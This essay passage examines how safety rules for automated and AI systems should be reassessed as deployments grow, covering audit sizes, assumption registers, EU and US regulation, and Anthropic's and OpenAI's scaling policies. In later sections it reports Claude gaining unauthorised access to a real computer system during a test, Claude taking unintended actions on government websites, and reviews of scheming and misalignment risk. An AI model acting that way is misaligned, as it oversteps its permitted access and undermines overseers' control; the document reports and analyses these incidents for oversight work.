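Automation can make the problem worse. In a British proposal, software would report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals now find some mistakes by comparing radiologists' reports, but these X-rays would have only the software's report. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* therefore suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software calls normal. The paper argues that reports of harm are not a sufficient safeguard, because staff report few of the problems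 they have with medical devices.

### When OpenAI reports a user to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenes of gun violence. The flag worked as intended, and the case went to human reviewers. They banned the account but didn't tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", as O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, later wrote to a Canadian minister. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second account.

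By then, OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for reporting users. Gizmodo had described an earlier rule that let reviewers report someone who posed an imminent threat to others. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still requires an imminent and credible risk, but reviewers can now find one even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked on the criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, and that the company would report the banned account if it discovered the account today.

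That timing suggests OpenAI changed its rule before the shooting. If it had then applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, it might have reported this one in time. O'Leary didn't say whether anyone had reviewed old cases. An organisation that lowers a threshold should at least consider reviewing them, because people it cleared under the old rule may still be dangerous.

There is no public evidence that ChatGPT's growth caused the failure. Van Dort reports in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, so overworked reviewers don't seem to have rushed the case. A rule that required signs of imminent planning would probably have led to the same decision with a hundredth of the users. Growth does mean that OpenAI will encounter more such users. It might also have left reviewers with less time overall, but OpenAI hasn't published the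 figures on flags, staffing and referrals that would show whether it did.

Outsiders still know little about how the new criteria work. OpenAI reported more than 200 users to the authorities between July and September 2026, but gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't disclose how many reports led to charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. British Columbia, which is suing the company, says OpenAI refused to give it the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

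It doesn't follow that OpenAI should report everyone who worries its reviewers. Suppose they see 10,000 troubling accounts in a year that fall short of the criteria for reporting, and five of the owners later attack someone. Reporting them all would send the police after 9,995 people who were never going to attack anyone. Even if a rule picked out four of the five attackers and only a tenth of the others, just 0.4% of the people it picked out would be attackers. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises with any threshold for such a rare event.

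False reports can do serious harm. OpenAI has pointed to the risk of police visiting people who may have broken no law, and Van Dort notes that such visits can escalate. In Brazil, a man spent 54 days in detention after OpenAI passed on his conversations about killing his son. According to Rijo, he denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The report may have prevented a murder or jailed a harmless man, and OpenAI can't tell which from its own data. Fear of a police visit may also stop people from talking about violent thoughts, including people who want help resisting them.

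When the shooting happened, neither Canadian nor US law required OpenAI to report such threats, though both allowed it in emergencies. Van Dort proposes that companies report serious threats to a central tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. These experts would still face the same low base rate.

OpenAI can set a lower threshold for milder measures because mistakes do less harm. In October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that it might temporarily pause a user's account after several such conversations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). These measures protect privacy better than a police report, but they wouldn't stop someone who has already decided to attack.

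O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect potential violence. Selective labels will make that difficult, since the company usually learns what became of an unreported user only if the person makes the news. OpenAI could give outside specialists a random sample of unreported cases, with personal details removed, and ask them to judge the danger without telling them what it had decided. Having a second team recheck old decisions against the same criteria wouldn't solve the problem. The criteria were at fault in the June 2025 decision, so such a team might well have agreed with it.

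### How many cases a random audit needs

The size of an audit depends mostly on how common missed cases are. By the rule of three, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one must check about 3/m unflagged cases, where m is the share of them that are harmful. Finding one miss proves that misses occur but gives little information about how many there are. To estimate their number to within about 50%, the auditor needs to find around 15, which takes about five times as many checks.

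| Harmful cases among those not flagged | Checks to find at least one | Checks to estimate the number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 18 (Epic's alert at Michigan) | 55 | 280 |
| 1 in 490 (invented pilot) | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| 1 in 2,000 (invented police example) | 6,000 | 31,000 |
| 1 in 4,900 (invented larger deployment) | 15,000 | 75,000 |

Michigan could have discovered the problem with its sepsis alert by reviewing a few hundred records of patients the alert hadn't flagged. In the larger invented deployment, a reviewer who checks 60 cases a day would need about 245 working days to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, and about five years to estimate how many there are. The police example is harder because auditors would need to review 31,000 cases when only 10,000 arise in a year, and they would also have to recognise a future attacker from a conversation.

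An organisation can save effort by checking more of the cases that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the larger deployment misses 20 harmful cases a day, and ten of them are among the 2% of unflagged cases with the highest scores, where about one case in 200 is harmful. If the reviewer spends 50 checks a day on that group and ten on the rest, they should find the first miss in about four days, compared with 82 if they chose all 60 at random from the unflagged cases.

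To estimate the total, the reviewer has to weight each miss by the number of cases its check represents. A miss from just below the threshold counts as about 40, because the reviewer checks 50 of nearly 2,000 such cases a day. A miss from the rest counts as about 9,700, so finding just one would greatly increase the estimate. The reviewer would find one of these only every 970 working days on average, and they are the cases in which the detector was most confidently wrong.

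## Writing down a rule's assumptions and watching them

Control charts and audits help only if somebody has decided what to measure and which results should trigger a review of a rule. One way to settle this early is to list the assumptions behind each safety rule, along with a measurable sign that each assumption has failed. US Army planners began using such lists around 1990, and safety engineers have since adapted the idea for industrial plants, driverless vehicles and frontier AI models.

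### Why organisations miss the change

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in 1997 that work gradually moves towards accidents as managers try to cut costs and workers try to save effort. People notice an overspent budget or an exhausted team and pull back, but they rarely see the limit of safe operation until they have crossed it.

*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes this migration at the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak in 1984 became one of the worst industrial accidents in history. The plant was losing money and its owner had ordered cuts. Staff turned off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool, then raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning. An audit two years before the leak had found most of the practices that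 led to it, but the company never made sure anyone corrected them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights. The design didn't allow for such damage, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and the engineers came to accept it as an ordinary risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Her account adds to Rasmussen's theory of why practices change by explaining how people can see a warning sign repeatedly without being alarmed.

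A growing deployment can become less safe without anyone relaxing a rule. Leveson's example of an air traffic control system is closer to this than either theory. If the airspace becomes more crowded than the system's designers expected, controllers can follow every procedure and still have less room for error. Past success can be misleading here too, as when Waymo's confirmation checks coped with small power cuts.

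Success also makes people forget why a rule worked. James Dewar of RAND, an American research institute, writes in *Assumption-Based Planning* that the assumptions behind a successful plan can disappear into an organisation's standard procedures until nobody feels able to question them. Somebody has to decide beforehand which signs matter, because telling staff to be more alert is unlikely to help. Leveson argued in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry* (2013) that asking people to notice "weak signals" is asking the impossible, because there are always many odd events and most don't lead to an accident.

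### From signposts to safety cases

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) described RAND's original method in a report for the US Army, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*. Planners first list a plan's assumptions, then pick out the important ones that could plausibly fail within the planning period. For each, they define a signpost, an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption is weakening. They also plan "shaping actions" to keep the assumption true and "hedging actions" to prepare for its failure.

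RAND calls an assumption important only if the plan would have to change if it proved false. The Army expected to fight alongside allies, for example, but would have operated in much the same way alone, so this assumption wasn't important. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work was important because the plan depended on them.

Leveson adapted the method for safety engineering. RAND's planners looked for assumptions in documents and interviews, whereas Leveson finds them by systematically analyzing how each safety control could fail, including controls that depend on managers. She also adds regular checks for assumptions that were wrong from the start or failed in unforeseen ways. For each indicator, she requires a statement of how and when someone will check it and what they will do if the assumption has failed.

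She kept RAND's practice of asking whether an assumption could fail rather than how likely it is to fail, because engineers' estimates of likelihood are often badly wrong. Boeing assumed that a certain battery problem on its 787 would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but it occurred twice in the first 52,000.

UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, ties each indicator to a specific claim. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The standard prescribes the topics this argument must cover, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane define an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the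 measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to revise its argument. Waymo's alert for surges in requests would count as an indicator only if it had a threshold and supported a claim such as "agents answer within ten seconds".

A claim can be false even when its indicator looks fine, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. They also note that UL 4600 doesn't let companies rely only on counts of past harm and requires leading indicators as well, such as how often a fail-safe activates unexpectedly.

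Counts of harm are especially weak evidence in a pilot. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million kilometres without such an incident to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit.

A company can also use measurements to update its risk estimate, not just to mark a claim true or false. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, do this for aircraft that taxi autonomously. They connect safety indicators to the risk model behind the safety case, then revise the risk assessment as operational data arrive.

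Safety cases for AI need this kind of updating because AI systems change often. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which developers freeze after certification, with AI systems, which they keep retraining and connecting to new tools. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The argument also covered the model's immediate successors for four months, but it included no measurable criteria for when it would stop holding.

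The reviewers objected that Google DeepMind would spend those months trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe, such as planning and awareness of its own situation. They wrote that even a good safety case "degrades silently" without a way to trigger reassessment, and recommended that a safety case state which model versions, uses and capability levels it covers and which events require a new assessment. For a frontier model, those events should include a jump in test results or a wider deployment.

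### An entry for the $50 refund rule

The $50 refund limit from the first section can serve as an example. Suppose that in the pilot the shop's agent pays 100 refunds a day, averaging $30. Staff check a month of them and find that 2% were unjustified, such as refunds for "lost" parcels that had in fact arrived. Checking a refund before payment costs $3 of staff time. If the check catches every unjustified claim, it is worth doing when

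share unjustified × $30 > $3

which means when more than 10% of refunds are unjustified. The rule therefore makes sense at 2%, and its entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | The agent may refund up to $50 without review |
| Assumption | Fewer than 10% of these refunds are unjustified |
| Reason | A check costs $3 and the average refund is $30 |
| Indicator | Unjustified refunds in a random sample of 200, checked every week |
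| Trigger for re-evaluation | Ten or more in one sample |
| Owner | Head of fraud prevention, who must record a decision within seven days |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027, six months after approval |
| If nobody acts by either deadline | The agent pays only claims that the carrier's tracking records support, and the rest wait for a person |

The trigger is 5%, half the break-even point, so the shop has time to respond. If the true share stays at 2%, chance alone will produce ten or more unjustified refunds in a sample about once every two and a half years. If the share reaches 10%, the first sample will almost certainly reveal it.

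The reason for the 10% figure belongs in the entry because that figure can change too. If cheats learn about the limit and start claiming $48 each time, the average refund will rise. At an average of $48, checking pays off once just over 6% of refunds are unjustified. A manager who saw only "fewer than 10%" in the entry wouldn't know that the threshold had fallen.

The last line matters most if the owner has left or is too busy. The fallback makes some honest customers wait, but it limits the losses even if nobody has time to review the waiting claims. It also makes the failure easier to notice, because those customers will complain.

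Other researchers have proposed similar records. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, calls for recording the assumption, the signal, the threshold, the response with its deadline, and the person or body responsible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for documenting human oversight. Its main fields cover goals, staff, decision thresholds and how often monitoring happens, but none is specifically for a rule's assumptions or expiry date. A team could complete the template for the refund agent without recording why the limit is $50.

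Keeping such an entry up to date requires a weekly sample that costs $600, more than the $420 a week the pilot loses to unjustified refunds. A smaller sample would be sensible at first. At 10,000 refunds a day, the same 2% rate of unjustified refunds would lose $42,000 a week, while a sample of 200 would still cost $600.

### Which trigger would reopen the rule

The shop could reopen the rule on a fixed date, whenever volume grows tenfold, when a new group of users arrives, or when the weekly sample crosses its threshold. Three possible futures show how much the choice matters. In the first, refunds grow from 100 to 10,000 a day, and the share that is unjustified stays at 2%. In the second, the shop is paying 1,000 refunds a day when a way to cheat the agent spreads among existing customers, and the unjustified share jumps to 20%. In the third, the shop opens the agent to customers of outside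 sellers. These customers receive only 3% of all refunds, but 30% of their refunds are unjustified.

| Trigger | Volume grows, share stays at 2% | Existing customers learn to cheat | New customers cheat more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date, every six months | On schedule | Up to six months late | Up to six months late |
| Tenfold growth | At 1,000 and 10,000 refunds a day | Never | Never |
| New user group | Never | Never | Before launch |
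| Weekly sample | Only by a false alarm | Within a week | After about 16 weeks on average |

The weekly sample is the best trigger when existing customers learn to cheat. The shop would then lose $6,000 a day to unjustified refunds, while checking every refund would cost $3,000 a day, so each day of delay would waste $3,000. The sample and the seven-day deadline would limit the waste to about $42,000, compared with up to $550,000 if the shop waited for the six-month review.

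The sample works poorly for the new customers because there are so few of them. They raise the overall share of unjustified refunds only from 2% to 2.8%, even though their claims are clearly worth checking. Requiring a review of the policy before any new group gets access would avoid the delay, provided someone recognises the group as new. That is easy for a planned launch but hard when the users change gradually, as ChatGPT's did.

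Tenfold growth is a useful trigger for reviewing the rule because growth breaks the assumption that the shop can afford its worst day. The rule still makes sense on a normal day, even at 10,000 refunds, because unjustified refunds would cost $6,000 and checking everything would cost $30,000. But if a fault made the agent approve every claim at that volume, the shop could lose a hundred times as much as in the pilot, and a weekly sample might come too late. The shop could protect itself with a daily refund cap of $6,000, twice the pilot's normal payout. If volume grew tenfold and nobody revised the cap, the agent would reach it after a fifth of the day's refunds, which would be hard to overlook.

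An expiry date is the slowest trigger, but it is the only one that doesn't require anyone to guess what might go wrong. The shop should therefore use the weekly sample as its main trigger, track volume and new user groups to cover the risks the sample handles badly, and keep the expiry date as a backstop.

### Objections to keeping a register

People can't list an assumption they haven't noticed, and RAND's experience with the Army suggests that this is a serious problem. RAND researchers found 23 assumptions in one Army plan, eight of them implicit. When they later reviewed a sample from the list, only the implicit ones arguably met their definition of important. They were still able to find the implicit assumptions by reading the documents closely and talking to the people who wrote them. Dewar adds that a written list makes it easier for an outsider to spot what is missing.

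Ratiu and colleagues also propose a meta-indicator, which goes off when a loss occurs although no early-warning indicator has crossed its threshold. In the shop, a large fraud during a month of normal samples would show that an assumption was missing from the register. This method reveals the gap only after someone has suffered a loss, so it works better for refunds than for rare disasters. An expiry date can sometimes prompt a team to find the gap earlier.

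Registers can also become mere paperwork. Leveson reports that NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month on the space shuttle before it lost Columbia in 2003, and none helped predict the accident. RAND's test of importance and UL 4600's requirement for a threshold and a claim both help keep a list short. An early version of Leveson's approach identified 250 potential risks in NASA's new safety organisation, but most needed no continual assessment because NASA could handle them through design or contingency plans.

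A short register is still useless if the people making decisions don't consult it. Years before the Challenger accident, tests had disproved the assumption that a second seal would work independently of the first. According to Leveson, nobody recorded this in the database at the NASA centre where managers made the launch decision. Vague entries also weaken a register. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework only 50% for setting out its assumptions, because the framework acknowledged that its safety cases needed many assumptions but didn't say exactly what they were.

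The Bhopal alarm illustrates a third objection, that people will raise a trigger when it becomes inconvenient. Leveson recommends agreeing on the response before an assumption fails and, where necessary, giving responsibility to someone independent of the project's managers. The shop could also require the same approval for a higher trigger as for a new rule. Raising the trigger would sometimes be right. If the cost of a check rose from $3 to $6, the break-even share would double to 20%, and a trigger of 10% would be reasonable. Because the entry includes the original calculation, an auditor could tell whether a manager had raised the trigger for a reason like this or was simply tired of alarms. None of this would stop officials determined to hide a problem, as some were in Robodebt.

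Finally, frequent reviews take attention away from the problems they are meant to find. If a company had 40 rules with five indicators each, and all 200 indicators had the same false-alarm rate as the refund sample, it would get about three false alarms every two weeks. Leveson warns that engineers start to work around safety approvals that take too long, and suggests treating a rise in approval times as an indicator. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends re-examining only the claims and tests that a change affects, rather than certifying the whole system again. For the refund rule, a first review might check another 200 refunds, which would cost $600 and expose most false alarms.

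These replies make the method workable for a small number of important rules. They are less convincing for a company that wants to monitor every assumption behind every rule, because it would need many more reviewers or have to accept slower responses.

### Evidence that the method works

There is little direct evidence that such registers prevent accidents. Dewar and colleagues wrote that no short-term test could prove a planning method effective, and that even years of watching one plan would not be enough without a rival plan for comparison. They judged their method a success because Army planners found it useful. In his later book, Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans assumed in late 2000 that the economy would keep booming. His team pointed out this assumption, but the market fell before the company had fully considered what to do.

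The best test of whether the method finds new warning signs comes from a drinking-water treatment plant. Leveson describes researchers using a related technique there to identify 43 signs, only six of which the staff were already using. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to the plant's safety system. This shows that a structured search can find signs that experienced operators want to monitor, but not that monitoring them made the water safer.

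Evidence from AI oversight is similar. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who was responsible revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The researchers didn't measure whether correcting this weakness led to fewer bad decisions.

A company with many similar automation rules could run a better test by giving a random half of them registers and leaving the rest under its normal reviews. A separate team could then introduce harmless changes that break known assumptions, such as a batch of fake refund claims. The company could compare the two groups on time to notice and respond, number of false alarms, and staff time.

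## Laws and company frameworks that require a new assessment

Several laws require organisations to reassess an AI system when certain things happen, and some AI companies have published frameworks that commit them to new assessments. The laws are harder to drop than a register of assumptions, which a shop can stop keeping if it finds it inconvenient. But most of these legal and company triggers depend on changes to the model, so they may not apply when a deployment grows a hundredfold with the same model.

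### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets welfare benefits. Most of these were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

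One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The main trigger for a new assessment under the EU AI Act will be a "substantial modification". The provider (the company that develops the system) must reassess it after a change that the original assessment did not plan for, if that change either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. An employer changes the purpose of an applicant-screening tool by using it to decide which patients get treatment, but not by screening 100,000 applicants instead of 1,000. An organisation that puts someone else's system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's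 duties, as Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

Providers must also collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life. This post-market monitoring could reveal the effects of growth, but the Act doesn't require providers to track volume or review capacity. Providers must report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days, and investigate it.

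Deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, must monitor it and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer with only 24 seconds for each flag, like the one in the first section, could still have the necessary competence, training and authority. A regulator might argue that "support" includes enough colleagues, but the Act does not specify a number of reviewers.

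The rule that comes closest to requiring a new assessment when a deployment grows applies to public bodies and a few kinds of company, such as banks that use AI to score borrowers. Before first using a high-risk system, they must write a fundamental rights impact assessment that includes how often they will use it, which groups it will affect and how people will oversee it. They must update the assessment when they consider that any of this has changed. A welfare office that went from 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week would therefore have to update its assessment. But the office itself decides whether anything has changed, and it can record the new number of cases without hiring another reviewer.

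The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules start, until their design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private company could deploy a system in November 2027 and add users for years without coming under the high-risk rules, as long as it left the design alone, which would give it an incentive to avoid changes.

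Even without the delay, the high-risk rules would have covered few of the deployments described in earlier sections. Recovering welfare payments is a high-risk use, but the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, as Robodebt did. ChatGPT and Claude Code are general tools, and driverless cars mostly come under separate vehicle laws. Epic's sepsis alert is the most likely of these deployments to have been covered, because in Europe such software would normally count as a medical device.

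### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. In July 2025, it published a code of practice that companies can sign to help show they comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. European Parliament Research notes that following the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, and that only official standards can. The Commission hadn't yet asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models.

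The code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company must report on such a model's risks and update the report when it has reason to think its justification for accepting those risks is no longer valid. The code's examples include new capabilities, serious incidents, near misses and a material change in how people use the model. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

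On paper, this is the broadest set of triggers in any of these laws and frameworks. ChatGPT's shift towards personal advice could count as a material change in use, although someone at OpenAI would have had to recognise it as one. It is less clear whether flattery would count as a systemic risk. The code requires every signatory to assess four such risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It leaves companies to identify any others.

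Growth can also bring a model under these stricter rules. The Commission may designate a model that fell below the training threshold, and one criterion is its reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has 10,000 registered business users there. The Commission can also consider the model's abilities and other factors, so reaching 10,000 users doesn't by itself determine whether the model is designated.

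### The 45 million line

The EU's Digital Services Act has a much simpler trigger, the number of users. Online platforms and search engines must publish their average number of monthly EU users every six months. If that number reaches 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population, the Commission can designate the service as "very large". The company then has four months to assess the risks its service poses, including those to public health, children, elections and fundamental rights. It must repeat the assessment every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must also pay for an independent audit each year.

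The user threshold matters only if the law covers the service. In October 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, nearly three times the threshold. The Commission then had to consider whether a chatbot that searches the web is a search engine and, if so, whether the designation should cover the rest of ChatGPT. The scope matters because someone who talks to ChatGPT about suicide may never use the search feature.

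### Medical devices and voluntary guidance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a company to seek clearance again for a medical device if it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. This rule works better for a scanner than for an AI model that its maker retrains every few months. In 2022, Congress therefore let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the changes and how the company will test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks.

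A maker of sepsis software could, for example, get approval to retrain its model at each new hospital, on condition that the retrained model catches 60% of sepsis cases there without exceeding a set number of false alarms. It could then add hospitals without applying again each time. Each expansion would require local testing, which many hospitals skipped with Epic's original alert.

But the plan governs changes that the company makes. When the pandemic filled wards with sicker patients, nobody altered the sepsis model, so no change would have needed approval. A plan would have helped only if its testing rules also covered unchanged models. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in everyday use and which signs should prompt a closer look, but this request doesn't oblige manufacturers to do anything.

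The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, is also voluntary. It advises organisations to monitor deployed systems and decide how often to review their risks. NIST's later workshops on monitoring, described in the first section, collected the practical obstacles but did not set thresholds at which a company should reassess.

### What obliges Anthropic to reassess

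Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or sabotage by a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from 2023, set safety levels for increasingly capable models and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. That version also required Anthropic to test its models whenever the effective computing power behind them had quadrupled, or after three months of improvements to a trained model.

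A year later, Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six. Its latest tests had been three days late, and the company thought the shorter interval led to rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). The change may have been sensible, even though lengthening an interval just after missing it looks bad, because the delay was tiny and a rushed test can easily underestimate what a model can do.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company no longer promises to reach an acceptable level of risk regardless of what its competitors do, because it thinks that pausing alone could leave the least careful companies in the lead. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The current version of the policy, from July 2026, requires an extra analysis when Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly. It also requires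 one within 30 days if Anthropic finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research than those already analysed models do.

One of the policy's thresholds does account for risk created by use. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. An unchanged model could cross this threshold as Anthropic's staff give it more of their work. But both situations that require an extra analysis involve a model that goes beyond those Anthropic has already assessed, so Anthropic would probably not assess a gradual increase in the use of an old model until the next scheduled report.

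Anthropic used to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had ordinary security clearance. In July it limited access to a group of at least 200 employees, partly because the company was growing. This protects secrets better, but a smaller share of the staff can now check the full report for mistakes.

### Regular reports and a missed gap

Scheduled reports can expose problems that no event would have prompted anyone to review. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, notes that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and retroactively downgraded its February verdict on the risk. The schedule gave Anthropic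 an occasion to correct the record, but the February report was published without anybody noticing that the filters were off.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, thinks regularly assessing a whole company is a much more promising way to judge the risk of misaligned models than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. The blogger thezvi was initially sceptical of Anthropic's reports but came to value them because they revealed alarming facts that the company didn't have to disclose (thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

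Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a trigger has been met. It can be met if AI progress reaches twice its normal pace, probably because AI is doing much of the research, and is likely to accelerate further. If models normally gain the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale each year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

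On 10 November, Anthropic told US financial regulators that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). In an earlier filing, it had warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in a second one it added that this had already happened. Five days before the announcement, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that Anthropic's models met the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been met by then.

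The trigger rightly includes expected progress, because a company that waits for proof of acceleration will start its review late. But outsiders then have to trust a forecast they can't see.

### Who checks Anthropic's answers

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer approve each risk report, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create the same risks anyway. An outside reviewer must review the report if it covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also request an outside review. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

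It is unclear whether the November announcement makes outside review compulsory. The policy refers to models that cross the threshold, but Anthropic based its announcement on future models and still doesn't think its newest model has crossed it.

METR has reviewed several of the reports. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined that section of the August report. METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

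That doubt matters for any trigger that depends on a measured level of risk. If a method would give a dangerous model the same "low" rating as a safe one, the company could repeat the assessment every three months and never have cause to act. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report, but the reviewers shared Anthropic's overall conclusion, so they had no reason to exaggerate the weakness.

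METR can criticise Anthropic but can't make it do anything. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. The objection about Anthropic's power over METR is harder to answer. For a November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster.

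Preparing records for outside reviewers can reveal problems before the reviewers read anything. In August, Anthropic was assembling records for METR when it found a set that it had overlooked in an earlier search for security incidents. They contained an incident from January, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real computer system during a test (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). The company then searched 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out. At one minute each, reviewing those would take a person about 77 years of full-time work, so at this scale the company depends on its own model to look for the model's misbehaviour.

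### A rule that changed after incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, but then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that the police department involved in one case complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

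Anthropic reopened its rule on internet access because of incidents, and the rule stayed in place while at least one of them went unnoticed. Growth may have contributed, since running more evaluations gives models more chances to do something unexpected. But a single evaluation with internet access could have had the same result, and the published cases don't show that the number of evaluations caused the problem.

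### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. The version from April 2025 ties assessments mostly to deployments. OpenAI must assess every new frontier model before public release, and any agent, even one for internal use, that substantially advances what AI can do. It must also reassess an existing model if a significant change in its deployment means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples include letting customers fine-tune the model and publishing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

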